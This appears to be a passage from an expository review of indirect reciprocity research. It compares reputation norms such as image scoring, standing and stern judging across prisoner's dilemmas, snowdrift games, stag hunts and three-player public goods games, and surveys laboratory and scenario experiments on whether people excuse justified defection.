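The best evidence for the classic explanation is that image scoring fails and simple standing works, although they differ only in how observers judge Carl when he refuses Dora. Simple standing excuses him, which is enough to keep unconditional helpers (ALLC) from invading. Excusing him is also necessary in the standard model, since all 24 stable and cooperative norms up to third order do so.

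Both results come from the donation game, where Carl always saves 1 by refusing. In some other kinds of encounter, he loses by refusing, so an excuse alone isn't enough to make refusing worthwhile.

### Three kinds of encounter

In *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026) looked for norms that work in several kinds of games. In their model, two players meet and decide at the same time whether to help. The table gives your payoffs in one example of each kind of game.

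| Game | Both help | You help, the other refuses | You refuse, the other helps | Both refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (the donation game) | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Snowdrift game | 5 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, as before, refusing to help always earns you more. In a snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would prefer that the other shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, and each does best by doing what the other does. Peña and colleagues considered only games in which two players earn the most in total by helping each other.

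After each encounter, an observer gives both players new reputations, and everyone else adopts the observer's view. The observer can take into account both players' previous reputations and both acts, which gives 16 possible situations and therefore 2¹⁶ = 65,536 assessment rules. Pairing each of these with each of the 16 action rules gives 1,048,576 norms to test. For each norm, Peña and colleagues calculated how often people help, and in what share of games of each kind the action rule earns strictly more than all 15 alternatives.

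When they set execution and assessment errors to 2%, 1,024 norms were both highly cooperative and highly stable. Under all of these norms, good players help good partners and refuse bad ones. The norms are also what Peña and colleagues call consistent, meaning that observers judge a player good if he follows the action rule and bad if he doesn't, at least when his partner follows it too.

Image scoring is inconsistent for discriminators because Carl follows their action rule when he refuses Dora, yet observers think worse of him for it. Under every consistent norm among the 1,024, observers excuse Carl, since he is doing what the rule prescribes. But consistency also requires them to disapprove if he helps Dora, and it determines how they judge players whose own reputation is bad.

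### Why only two of the leading eight are consistent

All of the leading eight norms tell a good player to refuse a bad partner, but under L1, L3, L4 and L7, observers also approve if he helps. L5 and L8 avoid this inconsistency but have another. Both tell a bad player to refuse another bad player, but observers approve of both helping and refusing under L5, and of neither under L8. Only L2 (consistent standing) and L6 (stern judging) have neither inconsistency.

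The next table shows in which games each norm is stable when intended help never fails and assessment errors are very rare.

| Norm | Prisoner's dilemmas | Snowdrift games | Stag hunts |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | All | All | None |
| L2, consistent standing | All | All | All |
| L3, simple standing | All | None | None |
| L4 | All | Two thirds | None |
| L5 | All | None | All |
| L6, stern judging | All | Two thirds | All |
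| L7, staying | All | None | None |
| L8, judging | All | None | All |

The four norms that fail in stag hunts (L1, L3, L4 and L7) are those under which observers approve of helping bad players. Suppose Carl is good and meets Dora, who is bad. Under all of the leading eight, a bad player helps a good partner, so Dora helps. Carl saves 1 by refusing in the donation game, but in the stag hunt above he gets 3 by refusing and 4 by helping. Under the four norms he keeps his good reputation either way, so in the stag hunt he does better to help her. An ALLC player would help her, which is why ALLC invades.

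Under the other four norms, Carl loses his good reputation if he helps Dora. He gets 4 from that encounter, but his next partner is probably good and refuses to help him. Carl helps that partner anyway to regain his good reputation, and gets 0. If he refuses Dora instead, he gets 3, then another 4 when he and his next partner help each other. Over the two encounters, he gets 7 if he refuses Dora and 4 if he helps her.

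Under simple standing, discriminators and unconditional helpers have equally good reputations, and in a stag hunt this tie favours the unconditional helpers. A consistent norm removes the tie. Peña and colleagues prove that, without execution errors, a norm is consistent if and only if those who follow its action rule have good reputations more often than any mutant with a different action rule.

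### Contrition

Consistency isn't always enough in snowdrift games. Suppose two bad players meet under stern judging, with the payoffs above. A player who follows the rule refuses to help and gets 0. Observers approve, so he and his next partner help each other, and he gets 5. A mutant who helps instead gets 3 in the first round. Observers disapprove, so his next partner refuses him, but he helps again and gets another 3. His total of 6 is more than the 5 that the rule-follower gets, so he can invade.

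Peña and colleagues call this mutant contrite. When his own reputation is bad, he helps everyone, even another bad player. Under stern judging he can invade only in the one-third of snowdrift games where helping someone who refuses to help yields a high enough payoff. Under L3, L5, L7 and L8 he can invade in all snowdrift games, because helping another bad player harms his reputation no more than refusing would.

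Contrition is already part of the action rule under L1 and L2. Peña and colleagues study the same limit of rare errors. They prove that a norm under which nearly everyone is good and helps is stable in every game of all three kinds if and only if it is consistent and its action rule is both discriminating and contrite. There are 256 such norms, and L2 is the only one of the leading eight among them. It is also the simplest of the 256, because observers can ignore what the partner did.

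An earlier study by Nakamura and Ohtsuki covered the same three kinds of games but found no norm that was stable and cooperative in all of them. Its observers ignored the player's own previous reputation, so they couldn't follow L2, which requires them to approve when a bad player helps another bad player but disapprove when a good player does the same.

### A correction or a generalisation?

The new results strengthen the classic account for prisoner's dilemmas. All of the leading eight are stable in every prisoner's dilemma, not only in the donation game. A player in such a game always gains immediately by refusing, so Carl will refuse Dora whenever he has an excuse.

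Six inconsistent norms are stable and cooperative in prisoner's dilemmas, so Peña and colleagues go too far, at least for those games, when they call consistency "the common ingredient of every stable, cooperative moral system". Consistency matters when a single norm has to work in very different games. As they point out, a society could instead use L3 in prisoner's dilemmas, L1 in snowdrift games and L5 in stag hunts. All three norms are inconsistent, but each is stable in its game. But everyone would have to recognise which game they were playing and switch norms together.

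Norms must still excuse justified defection in the larger set of games. Among norms under which nearly everyone is good and helps, any norm that keeps out both ALLC and ALLD in all three kinds of games must require good players to refuse to help bad ones and let those who refuse stay good. In the donation game, observers can either approve or disapprove of helping bad players, but if the same norm also has to work in stag hunts, approval lets ALLC invade.

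Some of these invasions would be very slow. In the stag hunt above, with an assessment error of 2% and no execution errors, discriminators under simple standing earn 3.90 per encounter and ALLC earns about 0.02 more. The contrite mutant's advantage under stern judging is only about 0.0004, because two bad players meet just once in 2,500 encounters. In a group of 100, chance would affect the outcome far more than an advantage that small.

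The search also turned up consistent norms that work differently from the leading eight. Under 256 of them, a player with a bad reputation refuses to cooperate with anyone and regains a good reputation by refusing. Peña and colleagues compare this to honour cultures, in which people restore their standing by retaliating instead of apologising. These norms are stable in all snowdrift games and stag hunts but in only two thirds of prisoner's dilemmas. In the donation game, they require b > 2c. The secondary sixteen have the same requirement, and under them a bad donor also regains a good reputation by refusing to help someone good.

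### When three people share a pot

Refusing to cooperate is harder to aim at one person in a group. Suppose Ana, Ben and Dora can each pay 1 into a common pot, which is then doubled and divided equally among them. If all three pay, each gains 1. If only Dora refuses, she gains 1.33, while Ana and Ben gain 0.33 each. Ana can stop paying in response to Dora, but then Ben also loses, even though he has a good reputation.

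*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what observers should think of Ana. In its model, people play in groups of three, reputations are public, and players and observers know how many of the other two players are good. The paper tests all 262,144 combinations of action rule and assessment rule, with a 2% rate for each kind of error.

When the pot doubled, 656 combinations were cooperative and evolutionarily stable. When it grew by only 10%, 128 were left, and these had also sustained the most cooperation when the pot doubled. Under all 128, observers agree on five verdicts:

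- If both of the others are good, a player who pays gets a good reputation and a player who refuses gets a bad one, whatever his own reputation was before. This accounts for four verdicts.
- If exactly one of the others is bad, a good player who refuses stays good.

The other seven verdicts can go either way, which gives 2⁷ = 128 rules. In groups of two, the same five verdicts are the ones the leading eight share.

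Wei and colleagues explain why good players need to stop contributing when one of the other two players is bad, not only when both are. A rare free-rider nearly always meets two good players, each of whom sees one good and one bad partner. If they keep contributing, he never loses anything by free-riding. Groups with two bad players are so uncommon that how observers judge acts in them hardly matters.

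Observers therefore have to excuse Ana even though she has also withheld help from Ben. This goes further than excusing Carl, whose refusal affected only Dora.

Wei and colleagues call their principle, "all good, help; one bad, halt", both necessary and sufficient, but it is necessary only for the highest levels of cooperation or when the pot grows very little. When the pot doubles, the other 528 stable combinations do not follow the principle.

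They also mention Suzuki and Akiyama's earlier finding that image scoring can sustain cooperation in groups of three if players help only when both of the others are good. This can't be strictly stable if every action rule is allowed as a mutant, for the same reason as in the donation game. When the pot doubles, paying costs a player a net 1/3 whatever the others do.

Even a norm that follows the principle may leave a population stuck with little cooperation. With two players and public assessment, the share of people with good reputations always settles at the same level, wherever it starts. But in groups of three, 12 of the 128 combinations have two possible outcomes when observers wrongly assign bad reputations much more often than good ones. One outcome is highly cooperative, and in the other nearly everyone has a bad reputation and refuses to cooperate.

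Under these 12 combinations, a bad player finds it hard to regain a good reputation unless he meets good players, sometimes two at once. Such meetings almost never happen when good players are rare, so if their share of the population starts below a certain level, it falls further. In the example that Wei and colleagues examined, this problem persisted only when wrongly assigned bad reputations were more than about 20 times as common as wrongly assigned good ones.

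### When norms compete

A stability test doesn't show how a norm became common, or whether a norm with different verdicts could replace it. In *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations*, Murase and Hilbe (2024) let all 2,080 distinct norms up to third order compete in the donation game. The population had 50 members, who all observed every act but held private opinions.

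In their model, one player at a time switches to a new norm at random. The others may copy him if he earns more, and his norm either takes over or disappears before the next one arrives. For every pair of norms, they estimated how likely one was to replace the other. This took about 550 million simulations of a million encounters each, run on a supercomputer.

When players could use only second-order norms, almost nobody helped. With third-order norms, players helped less than 20% of the time on average, although several of the leading eight, all of which excuse justified defection, were among the most common norms.

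The populations went through a cycle much like the one Nowak and Sigmund had found in 1998. L1, L2 and L7 could replace ALLD. Under L1 and L7, observers approve of helping bad players, so ALLC did about as well as players using those norms and could take over by drift. L2 resisted ALLC better, but norms such as L1 and L3 earned more than L2 and replaced it. Once ALLC was common, ALLD took over again. Private disagreement contributed to the cycle by making justified refusals risky.

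Simple standing (L3) is stable once common, at least against a limited range of mutants, but it almost never replaced ALLD, because defectors can improve their reputations under it by refusing to help one another. It could become common only after another cooperative norm had replaced ALLD.

The outcome changed when Murase and Hilbe divided the population into many groups of 50. Players interacted only within their own group and usually copied its members, but occasionally copied someone from another group. With third-order norms, almost everyone helped over a wide range of benefits and error rates. With second-order norms, players still tended to help less than half the time.

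A few groups of defectors always survived in the divided population. They kept unconditional helpers (ALLC) from spreading everywhere, since defectors can easily take over a group of such helpers. Nowak and Sigmund similarly found in 1998 that cooperation lasted longer if defectors appeared often. There must be many groups, or this variety disappears and cooperation fails.

The most successful norm in the divided population was L1. Its assessment rule differs from image scoring in only one of the eight verdicts, in that a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good. This result strongly supports the classic explanation, but excusing justified defection was enough only because the population was divided.

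L1 is also one of the norms that fail in every stag hunt. L2 is the only one of the leading eight that is stable in all three kinds of games, but it seldom lasted here. The two studies differ in the games they use and in whether opinions are public, so neither norm is best in general. Murase and Hilbe also discuss a model by Kessinger and colleagues in which people interact with members of other groups but share all their opinions within their own. In that model, evolution favours stern judging, which did badly in Murase and Hilbe's simulations.

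### Good in one group, bad in another

So far, each observer has judged everybody by one standard, but people usually belong to several groups at once. Suppose Ana can afford to contribute to a repair fund for her street or to flood defences for the whole town, but not both. If she pays for the flood defences, the town thinks well of her, but her neighbours see someone who gave nothing to the street. They may refuse to help her and regard their refusal as justified, even though nobody has made a mistake about what she did or about anyone's reputation.

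*Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation* (Schnell and Muthukrishna, 2024) models this kind of conflict. It extends a 2004 model by Panchanathan and Boyd, in which people help only those who have contributed to a public good. Refusing to help then punishes people who didn't contribute. Because refusing also saves the punisher money, nobody is tempted to leave the punishing to others, as they would be if it cost them money.

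In Schnell and Muthukrishna's model, each player belongs to a small local group inside a larger global one. Some players decide whom to help by looking at contributions to the local group, and others by looking at contributions to the global group. Reputation in the local group can then undermine cooperation in the global group, even when players could earn more by cooperating globally. Calling a refusal selfish or justified assumes that players agree on which group a good member should help, but players in this model disagree about that.

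## Do people excuse justified defection?

All of the leading eight norms excuse Carl for refusing Dora. It is hard to test whether people do the same, because most behavior in an experiment fits both image scoring and standing. Under both rules, donors help people who have helped and refuse people who have refused a helper. The rules differ only on how to treat someone who refused a refuser. A test therefore has to compare two recipients who both refused, one like Ana and one like Carl, and let donors see who each recipient refused. It also needs many refusers, and groups that cooperate more have fewer of them.

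### A player who never helps

In *Cooperation through image scoring in humans* (2000), Wedekind and Milinski had eight groups of ten Swiss students play a donation game under pseudonyms. Giving cost the donor 2 francs and brought the recipient 4, and everyone took six turns in each role. Donors could see all of the recipient's earlier choices. In seven of the eight groups, recipients who got money had higher average image scores than those who got none. Donors would also have favored recipients with good records if everyone had used standing.

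In *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001) tried to distinguish between the two rules by secretly telling one player in each group never to help. Under both rules, donors should refuse to help this player, but they lose reputation for refusing only under image scoring.

*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) reports an experiment in which 23 groups, each with six ordinary participants and one planted refuser, played 16 rounds. Donors who refused to help the planted player were refused by the others almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts. These donors seem to have expected this, since they made up for it by refusing other people less, which would be pointless if observers excused justified refusals.

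In 12 of the groups, the experimenters also gave participants second-order information, but it made no obvious difference. Milinski thinks this was probably because everyone had already watched all the earlier encounters.

### Two refusals on the screen

*Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2005) controlled more tightly what donors knew. Its 192 participants, mostly undergraduates, played 14 rounds and never met the same person twice. A gift was worth $1.25 to the recipient and cost the donor either $0.25 or $0.75. Some donors knew nothing about the recipient, some knew whether he had helped or refused the last person he could have given to, and some also knew whether that person had helped or refused someone before.

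Donors with this second-order information gave the most at both costs. The table shows how often they helped.

| What the recipient last did | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|
| Helped a helper | 91% | 66% |
| Helped a refuser | 80% | 49% |
| Refused a refuser | 75% | 32% |
| Refused a helper | 50% | 29% |

Comparing the last two rows tests whether donors excuse justified defection. The difference isn't statistically significant at either cost. It looks large at the low cost, but it is based on about 17 decisions, according to a recount in *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity* (Gaudeul, Keser and Müller, 2019).

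Second-order information raised giving mainly because donors became more generous to people who had helped. Averaged over both costs, they gave to 80% of these recipients, compared with 60% when they knew only the last act. Their rate of giving to people who had refused stayed about the same (35% and 39%).

### Several moral judgments in one population

Gaudeul and colleagues also built a model in which people need not agree on what is good. Each player carries a label instead of a reputation. The label records whether he helped or refused in his last encounter, and whether the person he faced had helped or refused before that. A donor can help or refuse people with each of the four labels, which gives 16 possible strategies, and each can express a moral judgment. For example, a donor who refuses only people who refused a helper treats justified defection as excusable.

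When mistakes are rare, the model has three stable outcomes. Universal refusal is always stable. If helping costs less than about a fifth of the benefit, unconditional helpers can coexist with donors who refuse only people who refused a helper. If it costs between about a fifth and a half of the benefit, as with a benefit of b = 3 and a cost of c = 1, four strategies coexist. All four help anyone whose last act was to help, but they differ in how they treat refusers.

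No single way of judging others takes over the population in the cooperative outcomes. In the two-strategy mixture, for example, unconditional helpers lose their advantage as they become more common, just like under image scoring.

Gaudeul and colleagues then tested the model on 168 people, nearly all students, in 14 groups of 12. Participants met a new partner in each of 11 rounds and didn't know when the game would end. They learned no outcomes until it was over, so they couldn't react to how others had treated them. Such reactions could have affected the results, since Bolton and colleagues' donors gave 71% of the time if they had received a gift on their last turn as recipient, but only 33% if they hadn't. The benefit of cooperating was 25 units and the cost was 5 or 10. In rounds 5 and 11, participants stated what they would do for each of the four labels. Their choices in round 11 were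 as follows.

| Whom the participant refuses | Low cost (84 people) | High cost (84 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 23 | 25 |
| Anyone who refused | 21 | 25 |
| Only people who refused a helper | 11 | 5 |
| Only people who refused a refuser | 13 | 6 |
| Everybody | 6 | 12 |
| Some other combination | 10 | 11 |

The first four rows are the strategies the model predicts, and just over three quarters of participants chose one of them. Gaudeul and colleagues see this as support for their theory. But all four strategies help everyone who helped, which other experiments had already found to be usual. Only 16 of the 168 participants excused justified defection while condemning selfish defection, and 19 did the reverse.

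The predicted proportions fit the data poorly in the low-cost groups. With the error rate of 7.5% that Gaudeul and colleagues estimated, their formulas predict that 94% of players in these groups would help someone who had refused to help a refuser, and only 9% would help someone who had refused to help a helper. The actual figures were 42% and 43%. In the high-cost groups, the formulas predict almost no difference (52% and 51%), which is closer to the observed 38% and 44%.

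We can also use the two experiments to work out what a selfish donor should have done. A label lasts for about one turn as recipient, so a selfish donor gains by helping if the extra chance of getting help on that turn, multiplied by b, exceeds c. In Gaudeul and colleagues' low-cost groups, people who had helped a helper got help 86% of the time, compared with 47% for those who had refused a helper. The benefit was five times the cost, so helping a helper brought in 0.39 × 5 = 1.95 for each unit it cost. The table gives the net gain from helping, with the cost set to 1.

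| Experiment | Benefit | Recipient who last helped | Recipient who last refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolton and colleagues, low cost | 5 | 1.06 | −0.75 |
| Gaudeul and colleagues, low cost | 5 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Gaudeul and colleagues, high cost | 2.5 | −0.13 | −0.28 |
| Bolton and colleagues, high cost | 1.7 | −0.38 | −0.72 |

A selfish donor does best by discriminating only in the first row, which depends on the small sample of refusers. In the other rows he does best by treating everyone alike, helping everyone when help is cheap and no one when it is expensive. He faces the same choice under image scoring. These are rough estimates from average responses. In Bolton and colleagues' experiment, people who gave more often ended up with less money under every treatment, by about 9 cents per gift on average.

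### Who asks why someone refused?

In daily life, people have to look for second-order information. *Reputation-based cooperation* (Swakman, Molleman and colleagues, 2016) tested whether they would. The 160 participants played 100 rounds in groups of ten. A player who helped gave up 200 points and the recipient gained 250, a much less favourable ratio than in the other experiments.

Donors saw the recipient's last three decisions. In 12 of the 16 groups, they could click on one of these decisions to see the record of the person the recipient had helped or refused. A click was free in six of these groups and cost 5 points in the other six.

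Participants clicked mostly on refusals, which accounted for 62.5% of requests when clicking was free and 87.5% when it wasn't. They asked most often about recipients with mixed records. In the fitted statistical model, the odds of helping were about 16 times higher after learning that the recipient had refused someone with three refusals than after learning that he had refused someone with three acts of help. This is the strongest evidence that some people excuse justified defection when their own money is at stake.

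That result describes only the participants who chose to look at second-order information, though. When Swakman and colleagues classified participants individually, the largest group responded only to what the recipient himself had done. These people helped 81% of recipients who had helped three times and 4% of those who had refused three times. A substantial minority also used second-order information, and all but one of them used it to judge refusals.

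A few participants resembled Leimar and Hammerstein's h = 1 player, who helps only when he needs to raise his own score. They helped 60% of the time when they had not helped recently, but only 15% of the time after helping twice.

In *Indirect Punishment and Generosity Toward Strangers* (2009), Ule, Schram and colleagues let donors help, refuse or punish, and buy second-order information for a small fee. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, conditional cooperators who used only first-order information were about twice as common as those who used both kinds.

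### Neither good nor bad

A donor's choice depends on both his opinion of the recipient and his own interests, so Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020) asked people only for their opinions. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* reports three online experiments in Japan, each with a different group of 200 people, who read about a donor and a recipient and then rated the donor.

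In the first experiment, a restaurant worker asks a colleague to take over her night shift. The worker either always covers for others or often takes time off for selfish reasons. In the second, a neighbour who asks for personal advice either gives advice kindly or talks about people behind their backs. The third describes a giving game in which the recipient donated in either all or none of her last five turns as donor.

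Participants rated how reliable the donor was, how much they liked him and how sympathetic they felt towards him, each on a five-point scale. The three ratings add up to a score between 3 and 15, with a midpoint of 9. The median scores were as follows.

| What the donor did | Night shift | Advice | Giving game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Refused a good recipient | 6 | 6 | 8 |
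| Helped a bad recipient | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Refused a bad recipient | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The median score for justified defection is exactly at the midpoint of the scale in all three experiments. The scores form a single peak in the middle, rather than the two peaks we would expect if some people approved, as under simple standing, and others disapproved, as under image scoring. Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that most people withhold judgment.

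Only the giving game defines a bad recipient as the theory does, as someone who refuses to help. In that game, justified defection scored just one point above selfish defection and two points below helping. Participants in an earlier scenario study by Mashima and Takahashi rated justified defection positively rather than neutrally. They also considered helping a bad person more generous than helping a good one, but less socially appropriate.

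### Can withholding judgment keep cooperation stable?

The answer depends on what "neutral" means. If a neutral reputation is halfway between good and bad, and others help a neutral person half as often as a good one, Carl's situation is like one in which observers recognise only half of all justified refusals. With b = 3 and c = 1, he then does better to help Dora.

But suppose observers leave Carl's reputation unchanged. If he was good, he stays good, so he saves 1 by refusing Dora and loses nothing.

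The staying rule (L7 of the leading eight) takes this idea furthest, because observers ignore everything a donor does to a bad recipient. Participants in the scenarios withheld judgment only when a donor refused to help a bad recipient, and they thought well of donors who did help. With two reputations, this is the assessment rule of L1, as Yamamoto and colleagues also note, though they leave open whether it is stable.

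Both rules pass Glynatsi and colleagues' test if opinions are public. The table shows what a donor gains by helping instead of refusing when everyone follows the norm, with b = 3, c = 1 and a 5% assessment error.

| Donor | Recipient | Staying (L7) | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | Good | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Good | Bad | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Bad | Bad | −1.0 | 1.6 |

Under both norms, a good donor does best by helping Ben and refusing Dora. A bad donor should help even Dora under L1, but not under the staying norm. The scenarios measured only how people judge, so they don't show whether people with a bad reputation behave this way. Private opinions would weaken both norms, as they did in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations.

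The 2020 scenarios gave no information about the donor's past, so a neutral rating could mean either a middling reputation or an unchanged one. Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025), in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, distinguished these meanings by also varying the donor's previous reputation. They used 18 scenarios, in which donors and recipients were good, bad or unknown, and showed each participant one.

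After refusing a bad recipient, good donors were still rated good, unknown donors were rated neutral, and bad donors were rated bad. This supports the second meaning, under which Carl keeps his good name. In other cases, reputations moved one step at a time. A good donor who refused a good recipient dropped only to neutral, and a bad donor who helped someone rose only to neutral.

Yamamoto and colleagues then simulated a population that judges this way, with b = 3 and c = 1. Defectors spread at first, but players who help good and neutral people and refuse bad ones eventually dominated, and nearly everyone got help.

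However, the simulation allowed only action rules that ignore the donor's own reputation, which excludes players who refuse whenever their own reputation is good and help whenever it is neutral. Like the h = 1 player under image scoring, these players would nearly always get help while giving it only half the time, so they could invade. Gradual judgments protect Carl from undeserved blame, but they also let Ana refuse Ben once without much harm to her reputation.

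### Why do so many people look only at the act?

Milinski suggests that people now prefer image scoring because standing may have failed so often in the past when observers were missing information. One gap in the chain of earlier refusals can leave an observer unable to tell whether the latest was justified. An image score is more robust, because someone with a score of +15 still has a clearly positive score if the observer missed a few of their acts.

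Missing information can't directly explain the laboratory results, since the experimenters often showed donors everything they needed to know. At most, it explains a habit participants brought with them.

Limited memory has the same problem as an explanation, because participants didn't have to remember what was on the screen. They still had to think about it, and Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants who refused to help only people who had refused a helper tended to score higher on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people look past a quick but wrong answer.

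People seem able to use second-order information, such as the recipient's reputation, also when judging people outside their own group. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* tested whether people save effort by considering this context only within their own group. The preregistered experiment split 604 people in Japan into two groups by their taste in paintings and had each person rate donors in 16 scenarios. Participants rated donors who had refused a good recipient lower than donors who had refused a bad one, whether they were judging their own group or the other. Group membership mattered mainly for donors who had helped, where the recipient's reputation made more difference if everyone belonged to the participant's own group.

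Charging for information made Swakman and colleagues' participants request it less often, even though a click cost only 5 points, a fortieth of the cost of helping. But many didn't use the information even when it was free.

The experiments may also be too short to reveal image scoring's weakness. The theory predicts a gradual decline over generations, but participants play for only an hour or two. Wedekind and Milinski's students had six turns as donor, which gave them little time to learn that refusing a refuser leaves them worse off.

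Swakman and colleagues' experiment gave participants more time, with 100 rounds. Helping declined over the game where second-order information was costly or unavailable, but held up until the last rounds where that information was free. We would expect this pattern if first-order judgment slowly undermines cooperation, but it is weak evidence. Average helping rates (51% with costly information, 48% with none and 60% with free information) didn't differ significantly, and the decline doesn't show that unconditional helpers had replaced discriminators.

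People can also agree in advance to excuse justified defection. In the eleventh century, the Maghribi traders of the Mediterranean employed agents overseas and wrote to one another about how these agents behaved. The economic historian Avner Greif, whom Bolton and colleagues quote, found that the traders agreed never to employ an agent who had cheated one of them. They also agreed that if such an agent later traded as a merchant, agents who cheated him would not count as cheats.
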